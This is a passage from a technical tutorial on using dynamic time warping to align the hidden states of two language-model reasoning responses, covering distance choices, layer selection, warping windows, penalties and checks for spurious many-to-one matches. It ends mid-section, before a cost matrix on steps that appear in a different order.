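Dominant coordinates do not always spoil a matching, though. In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) ran DTW with raw cosine similarity on the hidden states of XLSR-53, a speech model with strong rogue dimensions. They used 300 spoken examples of 30 Spanish words to search 1,000 recorded sentences. Among the ten closest sentences, 54.7% contained the word, against 16.8% with traditional sound features. Each search could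 return the recording its example came from, and they chose the best layer after seeing the results, so both percentages are somewhat inflated, but the gap between them is still wide.

Suppose every hidden state has the same large value *A* in one coordinate, and let *x* and *y* be the remaining coordinates of two states. When *A* is large, the cosine distance is approximately ‖*x* − *y*‖²/(2*A*²). In the example above, this gives 2/20,000 = 0.0001, as expected. All the distances shrink by the same factor, so the path with the smallest total distance stays the same. Similarities that are all near 0.9999 are therefore hard to read but may still produce a sensible matching. If the large coordinate varies from token to token, the distances no longer shrink by the same factor, and the matching can suffer.

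### When all the distances look alike

Removing dominant coordinates makes it more likely that all pairs of states will be nearly the same distance apart. Squared Euclidean distance is a sum of *d* terms. If the coordinates vary independently and on the same scale, the average of this sum grows in proportion to *d*, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √*d*, so the distances vary less relative to their average as *d* increases. For normally distributed coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between two random points averages about √(2*d*), with a standard deviation of about 1. With 4,096 coordinates, the average is 90.5, and almost all random pairs are between 88 and 93 apart.

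When the entries of a cost matrix are nearly equal, the plain recurrence favors diagonal steps because they produce a path with fewer pairs. If two responses have the same length, the result is the straight diagonal. If one has 40 tokens and the other has 100, an enormous number of paths have the minimum of 100 pairs, and tiny random differences in cost determine which path is selected. A neat diagonal can therefore appear even when the hidden states contain no usable information about which tokens correspond.

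Distances between real hidden states bunch less tightly, because the coordinates are correlated. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) projected each state in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B onto the directions spanned by earlier states in the same text. With 500 tokens of context, this explained up to 80% of the variance. Bunching depends on how many directions vary independently, not on the number of coordinates. With 50 such directions, the standard deviation of the distances would be about 10% of their average, against 1% with 4,096. Whitening gives all 4,096 directions equal weight, which brings back the tightest bunching. Keeping a few dozen or a few hundred components of standardised states is a reasonable compromise.

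The spread of values in the cost matrix is easy to check before running DTW. If their standard deviation is only 1% or 2% of their mean, and no band of low values is visible, the path will depend mostly on the DTW recurrence rather than on differences between the hidden states.

### What makes two hidden states close?

Even a well-scaled distance can be small for reasons that have nothing to do with the step a response has reached.

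Two hidden states can be similar because their tokens are the same word. Li and Subramani trained linear probes on 25 models to recover a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". For English, accuracy started between 80% and 100% in early layers and fell with depth, while accuracy for grammatical features such as tense stayed around 90% or higher in all layers. In early layers, DTW may therefore mostly pair "340" with "340" and "so" with "so", which comparing the text could do without hidden states.

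Language and topic also strongly affect how similar hidden states are. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) used 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps, each rewritten for 20 topics and in four languages. The models read these texts rather than generating them, and each step was represented by the average of its final-layer hidden states. In Qwen3 0.6B, the average cosine similarity was 0.85 between texts in the same language, 0.30 between texts on the same topic and 0.26 between texts with the same logic.

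Shuffling the steps before the model read them left these figures almost unchanged, at 0.81, 0.33 and 0.30. This is the more worrying result for DTW because it suggests that raw final-layer states give little indication of where in an argument a step belongs. The changes from one step to the next were more informative. Their similarity was 0.17 for shared logic, compared with 0.07 for shared topic and 0.08 for shared language, and shuffling reduced the figure for logic to 0.02. Derivative DTW uses a similar idea, comparing slopes instead of values.

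A difference in language or topic acts roughly like a constant offset between two responses. It raises every entry in the cost matrix, so it increases the DTW cost more than it changes the matching. Subtracting each response's average state removes the offset. However, longer steps count for more in that average, so if a response has a long preamble, the subtracted average mostly reflects the preamble.

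A token's position in the text also affects how similar its hidden state is to others. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found a cosine similarity above 0.99 between any two tokens that came first in their texts, compared with 0.623 between other tokens. Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe the hidden states at a given position grew steadily through the text. The typical distance between two unrelated states may therefore differ between the start of a response and its end.

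Hidden states also carry information about progress through the response. Linear probes in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* predicted it correctly 28% to 36% of the time on traces of up to 16,000 tokens, compared with 10% for guessing. Adding information about the question did not consistently improve accuracy, so unrelated responses share this signal. The paper notes that the signal may partly reflect the token's position or the usual length of a trace, but its origin hardly matters for DTW.

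Rufail, Huang and colleagues describe the shape of this signal in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models* (2026). They applied principal component analysis and a frequency analysis to activations from Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen on a repeated arithmetic task and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a small subspace, the hidden state completed exactly one loop between the start and the end of the reasoning. The loop grew larger from layer to layer.

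Smooth waves alone are weak evidence, because the principal components of any slowly drifting sequence tend to look like waves. The interventions are more convincing. Disabling the attention heads most responsible for the signal made responses significantly longer. Moving the activations around the loop at a different speed changed the output length in a controlled way, and accuracy peaked at a speed factor of 0.85.

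Suppose the loop is a circle of radius *r* that every response follows at a steady rate. Token *i* of an *N*-token response and token *j* of an *M*-token response then differ, within this subspace, by a squared distance of

4*r*² sin²(π(*i*/*N* − *j*/*M*))

The circle adds nothing to the distance between two tokens that are equally far through their responses, such as token 20 of 40 and token 50 of 100. Token 20 of 40 and token 100 of 100 are half a turn apart, so the circle adds 4*r*².

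If the two responses have nothing in common, the part of the squared distance that doesn't come from the circle is about the same number *K* for every pair of tokens. With squared Euclidean distance, the total for a path is then roughly *K* times the number of pairs, plus the circle's contribution. A path close to the proportional diagonal keeps both parts small. DTW would therefore return a nearly straight matching between a multiplication and a word problem about train times, the same one that linear stretching gives. The circle's start and end coincide, so the opening of one response also resembles the close of the other, but the rules for a path prevent DTW from using that resemblance.

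Scrambling the order of the tokens is a poor control because it destroys the shared progress signal along with any real correspondence, so a path driven by progress alone would pass the test. A better check is to compare the result with those for unrelated responses of similar length, with their tokens in the original order. One could also remove the directions in which a probe finds progress, but this may remove content as well. When Rufail and colleagues replaced the natural loop with an artificial one of constant speed, the models' logic collapsed, and they concluded that the same subspace also carries information about numbers.

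### Which layer?

These influences change with depth. Word identity is strongest in early layers, and the progress loop is largest in late ones. Massive activations appear suddenly after a few layers (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B), stay almost constant through the middle of the model, and fade in the last few layers. Rogue dimensions were most severe in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

The middle layers are a sensible place to start, provided that the states are standardised. A middle layer does not avoid the diagonal described above, because progress was slightly easier to read there, at 35.9% accuracy in Qwen3-4B against 32.0% in an early layer and 31.8% in a late one. Late layers are also worth considering. Timkey and van Schijndel found that, after standardising, late layers agreed with human ratings of word similarity about as well as middle layers did, and concluded that rogue dimensions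 had obscured the quality of the late layers.

The choice of layer can make a large difference for no obvious reason. In the speech experiment, performance dropped sharply in layers 15 to 17 of 24, and Rosina Fernandez and colleagues could not explain the drop. Trying every layer and reporting the best one will overstate the result, so the layer should be chosen on a separate set of responses.

### Does the length of the movement matter, or only its direction?

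Furuya and Tanimura directly compared Euclidean distance and cosine similarity on language models. They used each measure to calculate a response's token-to-token movement, averaged it over all tokens and layers, and used the average to rank correct responses above incorrect ones. The table below gives the results on GSM8K, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The last column is 1 minus the second column.

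| Model | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (reasoning) | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning) | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| SmolLM3-3B (reasoning) | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (other) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (other) | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

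Cosine and the distance the hidden state moves perform almost equally on GSM8K once higher values mean more movement for both. Cosine similarity is high when movement is small, so a score of 0.17 for similarity is a score of 0.83 for cosine distance. Furuya and Tanimura read the reasoning models' low cosine scores as a failure of cosine, so their conclusion that the signal lies mainly in how far the hidden state moves, and not in its direction alone, seems too strong. By either measure, hidden states moved more in correct responses than in incorrect ones in the reasoning models, and less in the other two models.

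On MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, Euclidean distance slightly outperformed the reversed cosine score, by 0.03 to 0.07 in four of the five reasoning models, and tied with it in the fifth. The length of the movement may therefore add useful information on harder problems.

All of this concerns movement within one response. A distance that distinguishes large movements from small ones there may still be bad at finding the token in another response that belongs to the same step. A distance for DTW should therefore be tested on whether a token is closer to its known match in another response than to the tokens around that match.

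### One path for all coordinates, or one for each

DTW can use one warping path for all the coordinates, as it has so far, or it can run on each coordinate's sequence of values separately and add up the resulting distances. In the dtaidistance library, the first version is called dependent DTW and has its own function. The second is called independent DTW, and the library gives a short loop over the coordinates for it.

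*Generalizing DTW to the multi-dimensional case requires an adaptive approach* (Shokoohi-Yekta, Hu and colleagues, 2016) argues that neither version is right for all data. A shared path suits movements whose parts keep the same timing, but separate paths may do better when the parts can lag behind one another. The paper proposes a rule for choosing between the two versions for each sequence being classified.

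With squared Euclidean distance, the separate version never costs more. Each entry of the shared cost matrix is a sum over coordinates:

C(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ (*x*ᵢₖ − *y*ⱼₖ)²

The cost of the best shared path therefore splits into one part for each coordinate. Each part is the cost of some valid path for that coordinate, so it is at least as large as the cost of the coordinate's own best path. Adding up the coordinates gives

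separate cost ≤ shared cost

Euclidean distances must be squared to add up across coordinates. If two one-token sequences differ by 3 in one coordinate and 4 in another, their Euclidean distance is 5, but the distances in the separate coordinates add up to 7.

When DTW aligns each coordinate separately, it can give a low cost to sequences that differ. For example, if X moves right and then up, it passes through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and if Y moves up and then right, it passes through (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first coordinate is 0, 1, 1 in X and 0, 0, 1 in Y, which DTW can match at no cost. The same is true of the second coordinate, so the total cost is 0 even though the sequences make their moves in opposite orders, whereas the cost is 2 if both coordinates must share one path.

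Rotating the space by 45 degrees leaves the shared cost at 2, because rotation preserves the distances between points. The separate cost rises from 0 to 1. One new coordinate is identical in the two sequences, but the other is 0, −0.71, 0 in X and 0, 0.71, 0 in Y, and its best path has a cost of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

This matters for hidden states because their coordinates are partly arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, and adjusting the model's weights to match, would not change what the model does. The rotation would still change the separate cost. Trained models do treat some coordinates specially, as the massive activations show, but that is little reason to give each coordinate its own path.

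The separate version also needs 4,096 runs for each pair of responses and returns 4,096 matchings, so it doesn't give a single matching between the tokens of the two responses. A shared path is nearly always better for hidden states. Separate paths make more sense for a few probe outputs that have clear meanings and may change at different times, such as one for progress and one for uncertainty.

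### When the two models have different widths

None of the distances above can compare a hidden state from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 4,096 coordinates, with one from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 8,192. Even if two models had the same width, subtracting their coordinates would be meaningless, because coordinate 17 in one model has no particular relation to coordinate 17 in the other. Reducing both models' hidden states to 50 principal components doesn't solve this, because the components of one model need not correspond to those of the other.

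One solution is to learn a linear map between the two spaces. The researcher runs the same texts through both models, pairs their hidden states at the ends of words, where both tokenisations have a boundary, and fits a matrix that predicts one model's state from the other's. A matrix that maps 4,096 coordinates to 8,192 has about 34 million entries, and its outputs span at most half of the larger space's dimensions. Mapping both models into a smaller common space is usually more practical. The texts used for fitting should not include the responses to be aligned, and a test on other texts should confirm that each mapped state is closer to its true partner than to the states of neighbouring tokens. If it is not, the map may have learned little more than each token's position in the text.

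Another solution is to describe each hidden state by its similarity to a fixed set of reference texts. With 500 texts, each state becomes a list of 500 similarities. Each similarity is computed within one model, but the lists can be compared across models because they all use the same texts. This method loses any content the reference texts don't cover. The hidden states must also be standardised first, or rogue dimensions could make all 500 similarities nearly equal.

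Probes trained on the same labels in both models also give comparable outputs, as long as the labels cover what the comparison is about. Measurements that reduce each point on the path to one number are comparable too. *The Geometry of Reasoning* used curvature, defined as 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three points on the path. Within each of six models, the curvature sequences of texts with the same logic had correlations of 0.46 to 0.58, compared with 0.10 to 0.17 for texts that shared only a topic or a language. Curvature depends on the scale of the space, so each sequence needs standardising before DTW is used to compare one model with another.

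## When are many tokens matched to one, and what prevents it?

The two responses to 17 × 24 have 40 and 100 tokens, so every warping path between them must match some tokens of the short response to more than one token of the long one. Such many-to-one matches are often correct. The short response restates the question in 6 tokens and the long one in 45, so a path that keeps the steps together matches each of the 6 tokens to seven or eight tokens on average. In practice, each extra match adds some distance to the total, though it would add none if the matched hidden states were identical.

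DTW can also match a single point in one sequence to a long stretch of the other where neither sequence slowed down. Keogh and Pazzani (2001), in *Derivative Dynamic Time Warping*, called these matches singularities. They occur because DTW can adjust only timing, so it compensates for differences in value by warping time. Keogh and Pazzani started with two identical curves, which DTW matched point to point. When they changed the depth of one valley in one curve, two singularities appeared.

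They also measured how much DTW warps sequences that need no warping. They tested pairs of sequences recorded at the same moments, taken from acceleration sensors on a space shuttle, exchange rates against the Deutschmark, and electrical activity in the brain. The correct path for such a pair is the diagonal, so any matches beyond the diagonal's length are spurious. DTW's paths were on average 17% to 24% longer than the diagonal. The same mechanism applies to hidden states, but the percentages do not carry over because these sequences had only one number per point.

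A correct run and a singularity can look identical in the path, but they differ in the cost matrix. In a correct run, the single token is closer to its partners than to the tokens outside the run, while in a singularity it is about equally close to both.

### Why hidden states may invite singularities

A singularity requires a state that lies close to most others, and in a space with many dimensions the average state does. Suppose that, after subtracting the average hidden state from every row, the rows have typical length *r* and unrelated rows are roughly perpendicular. Two unrelated rows are then about *r*√2 apart, but a row at the average is only about *r* from each of them. With 4,096 independent standardised coordinates, these distances are about 90.5 and 64.

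A row can be closer to such a generic state than to its correct match. If two corresponding rows are each at distance *r* from the average and have a cosine similarity of *ρ* after the subtraction, the squared distance between them is 2*r*²(1 − *ρ*). This is less than *r*², the squared distance from either row to the average, only when *ρ* exceeds 0.5. Cosine distance on the centred rows avoids this problem because a row near the average has no consistent direction, so it is not especially similar to anything.

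Full stops, commas, line breaks and fillers such as "so" are obvious candidates for generic states because they can follow almost any content. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, which studies why strings of meaningless tokens can improve a model's reasoning, reviews earlier findings that commas are essential for contextual memory (2025) and that punctuation serves as a memory aid and a semantic cue. If a full stop stores a summary of 17 × 20 = 340, its state should be close to other states from that step, not to everything. *What Layers When* (2025) trained gates that let a model skip some of its computation, and punctuation had exceptionally high importance in all layers.

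Massive activations would have the opposite effect on punctuation, pushing it far from ordinary tokens. Sun and colleagues found them at some punctuation marks, mostly early in the text. But *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that tokens at boundaries in the text had a median size of 0.71 in the affected coordinates, compared with 0.73 for content tokens. The boundary tokens attracted 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention, but attention doesn't measure the distance between hidden states.

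The cost matrix for a pair of responses can be used to identify generic tokens. A generic token's average distance to all the tokens of the other response is well below the averages for the other tokens in its own response.

### Six tokens against three

Suppose six tokens of a long response correspond to three tokens of a short one, two to each. The distance is 3 between corresponding tokens and 5 between other pairs, except that the middle token of the short response, *y*₂, is generic and has a distance of 1 from every token in the long response.

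| | *y*₁ | *y*₂ (generic) | *y*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | **3** | 1 | 5 |
| *x*₂ | 3 | **1** | 5 |
| *x*₃ | 5 | **1** | 5 |
| *x*₄ | 5 | **1** | 5 |
| *x*₅ | 5 | **1** | 3 |
| *x*₆ | 5 | 1 | **3** |

The cells on the intended path sum to 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 14. DTW finds the path in bold, which sums to 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 10. This path matches the generic token to four tokens, including *x*₂, which should match *y*₁, and *x*₅, which should match *y*₃. No path can have a lower total, because every path includes the two corners, at 3 each, and at least four other cells, each at least 1.

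The error also makes the responses look more alike than they are. The average distance per pair falls from 2.33 on the intended path to 1.67.

### Windows

The usual defence is a warping window, which forbids cells too far from steady, proportional progress. For sequences of *N* and *M* tokens, one version allows the cell (*i*, *j*) only if

|*j* − *iM*/*N*| ≤ *w*

where *w* is the half-width. With *N* = 6, *M* = 3 and *w* = 0.5, *x*₂ can match only *y*₁, but *x*₅ can still match either *y*₂ or *y*₃. The best path now costs 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 12. The window has removed one of the two wrong matches, and *x*₅ remains with the generic token. Widening the window to *w* = 1 brings back the original path and its cost of 10.

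The window treats *x*₂ and *x*₅ differently because its centre line passes through the last corner of the table but misses the first by half a token. If both sequences were reversed, the same formula would correct *x*₅ and leave *x*₂ wrong. Herrmann and Webb (2021), in *Amercing*, describe this dependence on direction as a general flaw of windows when lengths differ. A centre line through both corners, *j* = 1 + (*i* − 1)(*M* − 1)/(*N* − 1), removes the dependence here, and a window of the same half-width then allows only the intended path. But allowing only one path reduces DTW to linear stretching, which happens to be right in this example.

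The best-known window is the Sakoe–Chiba band. Sakoe and Chiba defined it without scaling, as |*i* − *j*| ≤ *r*. They set *r* to 6 or 8 steps of 18 milliseconds, which is reasonable for two recordings of the same word. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) still gives the unscaled formula to prevent pathological alignments of robot movements.

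The unscaled band fails when one response is much longer than the other. A path between responses of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens must end at the cell (2000, 8000), where |*i* − *j*| is 6,000, so no path exists if the half-width is smaller than that. A half-width of 6,000 admits seven eighths of the table and allows the last token of the short response to match all 8,000 tokens of the long one. Some implementations automatically widen the band to the difference in length, so a user who sets the half-width to 100 unknowingly gets 6,000.

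*Dynamic Time Warping Algorithms* (Giorgino, 2022), the manual for the dtw package, distinguishes the two versions: "sakoechiba" is unscaled, and "slantedband" follows the line between the corners of the table. With a half-width of 400, a slanted band gives each token of the 2,000-token response at most 801 possible partners. This limits the size of a singularity, but as Keogh and Pazzani point out, a window does not prevent singularities.

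The Itakura parallelogram contains every cell that a path could pass through while keeping its slope between 1/*S* and *S*, for some chosen *S*. It is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, so it allows little difference in timing near the start. The parallelogram arises from limits on the slope of each part of the path, and Giorgino calls the idea that it was designed as a window a common misconception. When software applies only the outline, the path can still have long flat runs inside it.

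Any window can exclude the correct path. In the 17 × 24 example, the restatement ends at token 6 of the short response and token 45 of the long one. Proportional progress would put token 6 opposite token 15, so a slanted band needs a half-width of at least 30 to include the correct cell. At that width, a single short token can have around 60 partners, more than half of the long response. No half-width both includes the correct path and prevents serious singularities. The parallelogram has the same problem, since *S* would have to be 8.8 to include the correct cell.

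DTW gives no warning when this happens. It still returns the best path inside the window, and Müller notes that this path can be completely useless. A path that runs along the edge of the window for a long stretch is a sign that the alignment may be wrong.

In time series research, the standard way to choose *w* is to try every width from zero to the full sequence length in steps of 1% and keep the one that classifies labelled training sequences best. Hidden-state sequences seldom come with suitable labels, but a few dozen pairs of responses with step boundaries marked by hand could be used instead.

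### Slope limits and step weights

A slope limit restricts the path itself. Sakoe and Chiba introduced theirs because a short piece of a consonant sometimes matched an entire steady vowel, which is a singularity, though they didn't use that term. After *m* steps in a row along one axis, the path must take at least *n* diagonal steps before it can go further in that direction. A higher ratio *P* = *n*/*m* makes the rule stricter, and *P* = 1 keeps the slope between one half and two.

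Setting the limit to *P* = 1 gave the fewest errors on both word lists. It clearly helped with the 50 place names. For the ten digits, which are easier to tell apart, the limit made hardly any difference to the version of DTW that doubles the weight of diagonal steps.

Two people saying the same word rarely differ in pace by more than a factor of two, but two responses often differ in length by more than that. A path with slope between one half and two exists only if N − 1 ≤ 2(M − 1), where N is the longer length and M is the shorter. That rules out matching 6 tokens against 3 (5 is more than 4), 100 against 40, and 8,000 against 2,000. According to AudioLabs Erlangen, the librosa software library stops with an error in such cases, so the failure is visible.

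Müller also gives a looser rule with slopes between one third and three. In the six-to-three example, its best path has a total distance of 12 and gives the generic token three partners. This time the path matches *x*₅ correctly but *x*₂ incorrectly. The intended path is unavailable because the rule does not let a path begin with a run on the first token.

The looser rule forces wrong matches in the 17 × 24 example. By token 6 of the short response, the path can reach at most token 16 of the long one, so it cannot finish the restatement until token 16 of the short response. At least nine of the ten tokens in the short response's first multiplication must therefore be matched to the restatement, however good the hidden states are.

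Some slope-limited versions can also skip tokens. When the path moves two tokens forward in one sequence and one in the other in a single step, the token in between has no match and adds nothing to the total distance. The total therefore might not reflect a disagreement between two responses at that token.

Step weights change each path's total but don't rule out any path. Doubling the weight of diagonal steps makes the total easy to normalise, but it makes the singularity worse. In the example, the path with the lowest weighted total, 15, then matches all six long tokens to *y*₂.

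The opposite adjustment, multiplying the local distance on every non-diagonal step by a factor *X* greater than 1, favors the path with the singularity even more. The intended path then has a total distance of 7 + 7*X* and the path with the singularity has 7 + 3*X*, so the gap between them grows with *X*. The generic token's distances are small, so multiplying them adds little. Herrmann and Webb make the same objection to weighted DTW, a variant that multiplies each local distance by a factor that grows with distance from the diagonal.

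### Fixed penalties

Herrmann and Webb's alternative is to add a fixed amount *ω* for every non-diagonal step:

D(*i*, *j*) = C(*i*, *j*) + min( D(*i*−1, *j*−1), D(*i*−1, *j*) + *ω*, D(*i*, *j*−1) + *ω* )

This is called amerced DTW, after an old word for fining. With *ω* = 0 it is ordinary DTW. With a very large *ω* and sequences of equal length, the path stays on the diagonal. A detour away from the diagonal and back adds at least 2*ω* in penalties, so the path includes one only if it lowers the sum of local distances by more than the added penalty.

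One illustration uses three sequences, each with five 1s and a single −1. Compared with the first sequence, the −1 is shifted by one place in the second and by two places in the third. Ordinary DTW gives a distance of zero between every pair. A window can separate the third sequence from the first two or treat both shifts as mismatches, but no window can rank all three by how far the −1 has moved. With a small penalty *ω*, the distances from the first sequence to the second and third are 2*ω* and 4*ω*.

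On 112 standard datasets, a nearest-neighbour classifier was significantly more accurate with amerced DTW than with plain, windowed or weighted DTW. It did much worse than some rivals on one dataset, Rock, where tuning failed to pick a large enough penalty. *Proximity Forest 2.0* (2023) later used amerced DTW as part of a larger classifier. Slightly before amerced DTW, *End-to-End Adversarial Text-to-Speech* (Donahue, Dieleman and colleagues, 2020) added a penalty of 1.0 for each non-diagonal step when comparing generated speech with recordings.

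All this evidence comes from sequences of equal length. Herrmann and Webb left out the datasets with varying lengths, and Donahue and colleagues compared stretches of sound with the same number of time steps. The penalty is much less effective for two responses of different lengths. A path with *K* pairs has 2*K* − *N* − *M* non-diagonal steps, so the total penalty depends only on the number of pairs. *Parameterizing the cost function of Dynamic Time Warping* (2023) describes *ω* as a direct penalty on path length. But a singularity need not make a path longer. In the six-to-three example, both paths have six pairs and three non-diagonal steps, so their total costs are 14 + 3*ω* and 10 + 3*ω*. DTW chooses the path with the lower total, which is the wrong one, whatever the value of *ω*.

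Repeating rows of the shorter sequence solves this. If each of the three short tokens appears twice, both sequences have six rows, and the diagonal, which is the intended path, still has a cost of 14 but is now the lowest-cost path even without a penalty. Each copy of *y*₁ and *y*₃ needs its own match, so matching *x*₂ or *x*₅ to the generic token no longer reduces the total cost. If a penalty is added as well, it counts departures from proportional progress, as it does on the benchmark datasets. However, repeating rows makes the table larger (100 by 100 instead of 40 by 100 for 17 × 24) and favours even timing more strongly, which is wrong for a response with a long preamble.

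A second repair divides each column of the cost matrix by its average. The generic token's distances all stay at 1, but every column now averages 1, so they no longer stand out. The averages for *y*₁ and *y*₃ are 4.33, so the distances for their true pairs become 0.69 and those for their false pairs 1.15. The intended path now totals 4.77, less than the old winner's 5.38. If the long response also contains generic tokens, its rows need the same treatment. A token with many true partners also has a low average, so the averages should come from distances to unrelated responses. Both repairs work on an invented example with perfectly even timing, but this doesn't show that they work on real hidden states.

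A penalty can also grow with distance from the line between the corners, which makes it a soft version of the band. In the example, each wrong match is only 0.2 of a position further from that line than the right one, and its local distance is 2 lower. So the penalty would have to exceed 10 per position, twice the largest local distance, to correct the wrong matches. Some work on training one language model to imitate another uses soft bands that adapt to the data.

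Any additive penalty has to fit the scale of the local distances. A penalty of 1.0 would exceed most cosine distances, which cannot be larger than 2, but would hardly matter next to Euclidean distances of 90. Herrmann and Webb set the largest penalty to the average total distance along the diagonal for random pairs, then tested 100 fractions of it, most very small. For responses of unequal length, the upper limit could be the total distance after linear stretching. Every path between such responses includes at least |*N* − *M*| penalties, which add up to 60*ω* for 17 × 24. Subtracting this minimum makes totals easier to compare across pairs.

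### Comparing changes instead of states

Keogh and Pazzani's own remedy was derivative DTW. It replaces each value by an estimate of the slope at that point,

((*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ₋₁) + (*x*ᵢ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ₋₁)/2) / 2

and runs DTW on the squared differences between slopes. The estimate is the average of two slopes, one from the left neighbour to the point itself and one from the left neighbour to the right neighbour. The first and last points have only one neighbour, so they take the estimates of the points next to them. For hidden states, the formula would apply to each coordinate separately.

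The benefit is that a rising section no longer matches a falling one just because the two pass through the same height. On the simultaneous recordings, the paths were only 3% to 4% longer than the diagonal, compared with 17% to 24% for ordinary DTW. Keogh and Pazzani then took single sequences, made copies with a known local shift in timing, and in some copies added a smooth bump. They scored the misalignment from 0 to 1:

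| Height of the bump | None | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DTW | 0.0043 | 0.0547 | 0.1278 |
| Derivative DTW | 0.0034 | 0.0039 | 0.0053 |

Ordinary DTW and derivative DTW performed almost equally well without a bump. The largest bump made ordinary DTW's misalignment 30 times as large but barely increased derivative DTW's.

Unlike the bump, hidden states are not smooth, because the token changes at every position and part of the hidden state changes with it. Suppose a coordinate is the sum of a slow part, which moves by 1 over 20 tokens as the response goes from one step to the next, and a part specific to each token, which varies independently with variance *σ*². The slow part contributes only 0.05 to the slope estimate, so its square shrinks by a factor of 400. The variance of the token-specific part shrinks only to 0.875*σ*², so the slopes would mostly reflect which word follows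 which.

Differences in pace are a second difficulty for comparing slopes. If one response takes 45 tokens to do what another does in 6, its slopes are about 7.5 times smaller, so the distance between slopes is large exactly where warping is needed. Keogh and Pazzani's test did not involve differences of that size, because it shifted one point by 15 places and the others by less.

They smoothed noisy data before taking slopes, and hidden states need at least as much smoothing. One can average blocks of *b* tokens and take the difference between neighbouring blocks. Under the assumptions above, the slow part of that difference grows in proportion to *b*, and the variance of the token-specific part falls to 2*σ*²/*b*. The ratio of squared signal to noise variance therefore grows with the cube of *b*, so blocks of ten tokens raise it a thousandfold. Real token-specific parts are not independent,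 so the actual gain would be smaller. The results in *The Geometry of Reasoning* are consistent with this, since shared logic showed up in changes between the averages of whole reasoning steps.

Smoothing also dilutes generic tokens, because a comma averaged with nine other tokens no longer has its own row. This helps ordinary DTW as well. But the block must be shorter than the shortest step of interest. A block of ten tokens would merge the short response's 4-token answer with the addition before it. Coarse sequences can also align badly. Müller shows that halving the resolution of two sequences of 91 and 68 elements shifted the path noticeably, and that reducing it further made the alignment useless. For hidden states, it is sensible to start with ordinary DTW on lightly smoothed rows and to try derivatives only on blocks or whole steps.

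### What to report about a path

A singularity can't be detected from the DTW cost alone, so the path has to be measured separately. The most direct measure is the longest run of tokens matched to a single token. The table lists this for the paths in the six-to-three example, along with the share of steps that are diagonal.

| Rule | Partners of *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ | Longest run | Diagonal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
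| Intended path | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 of 5 |
| Plain DTW, or any fixed penalty | 1, 4, 1 | 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Scaled window, *w* = 0.5 | 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Slope between one third and three | 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Diagonal steps doubled | 1, 6, 1 | 6 | 0 of 7 |

The longest run is easiest to interpret by comparing it with the ratio of the two lengths, which is 2 here. A run far above that ratio is a reason to check the text and the cost matrix, but it may still be correct. The true path for 17 × 24, for example, has a run of at least 8 with a ratio of 2.5. If the single token is no closer to the tokens matched to it than to the other tokens of the long response, the run is probably a singularity.

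The share of diagonal steps detects unnecessary sideways moves, such as those in the last path. It does not detect the singularities in the first four paths, which all have the same share. A path can have at most min(*N*, *M*) − 1 diagonal steps, so the number taken should be reported with that maximum. For 40 × 100, even a perfect path has only 39 diagonal steps out of 99. Both figures can be computed from the list of steps that the dtw package returns.

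The third check is to repeat the alignment with several windows, for example half-widths of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the longer response, and report how far each token's match moves. If the path stops changing once the window reaches a certain width, the hidden states determine the path. If it keeps moving outwards and follows the edge of each window, either the responses differ greatly in timing or a generic token is drawing the path away. Giorgino's package also computes the area between a path and the line joining the corners, which gives a single number to plot against the half-width.

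A stable path may still be wrong. In one study that aligned speech with text, a band changed nothing, and nearly equal distances can produce a path close to the diagonal that no window would alter. The baseline for these figures, as for the DTW cost, comes from unrelated responses of similar length. Another useful check is to delete the punctuation rows from both sequences and align them again. If the matches between the remaining tokens shift by many positions, the punctuation was influencing the path, either as a generic state or because it carried real information about the steps.

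## What if one response has steps that the other lacks?

Windows and penalties change which tokens DTW matches, but it must still match every token to at least one token in the other response. This is a problem because one response often includes steps that the other lacks, such as checking an answer, abandoning a method or correcting a mistake.

*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) gives an idea of how common extra steps are. Deductions made up 62.0% of the steps in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, compared with 74.6% for gpt-oss-120b, because DeepSeek-R1 branched and changed direction more often. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces with 10% of the steps deleted did almost as well as models trained on the full traces, which suggests that many of the deleted steps were side paths.

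Suppose a short response has steps A, B and C, and a long one has A, B, a detour of three tokens D, D, D, and then C. Let the local distance be 0 between tokens of the same step and 1 otherwise. DTW has to match each D to B or C, so the total distance is 3, and it would be 100 for a detour of 100 tokens. Four paths tie for the minimum, differing only in how they divide the detour between B and C, though neither step corresponds to D.

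### Steps in a different order

One response to 17 × 24 might multiply 17 by 20 first and another might start with 17 × 4. Call the restatement A and the two products B and C. The cost matrix for A-B-C against A-C-B is:

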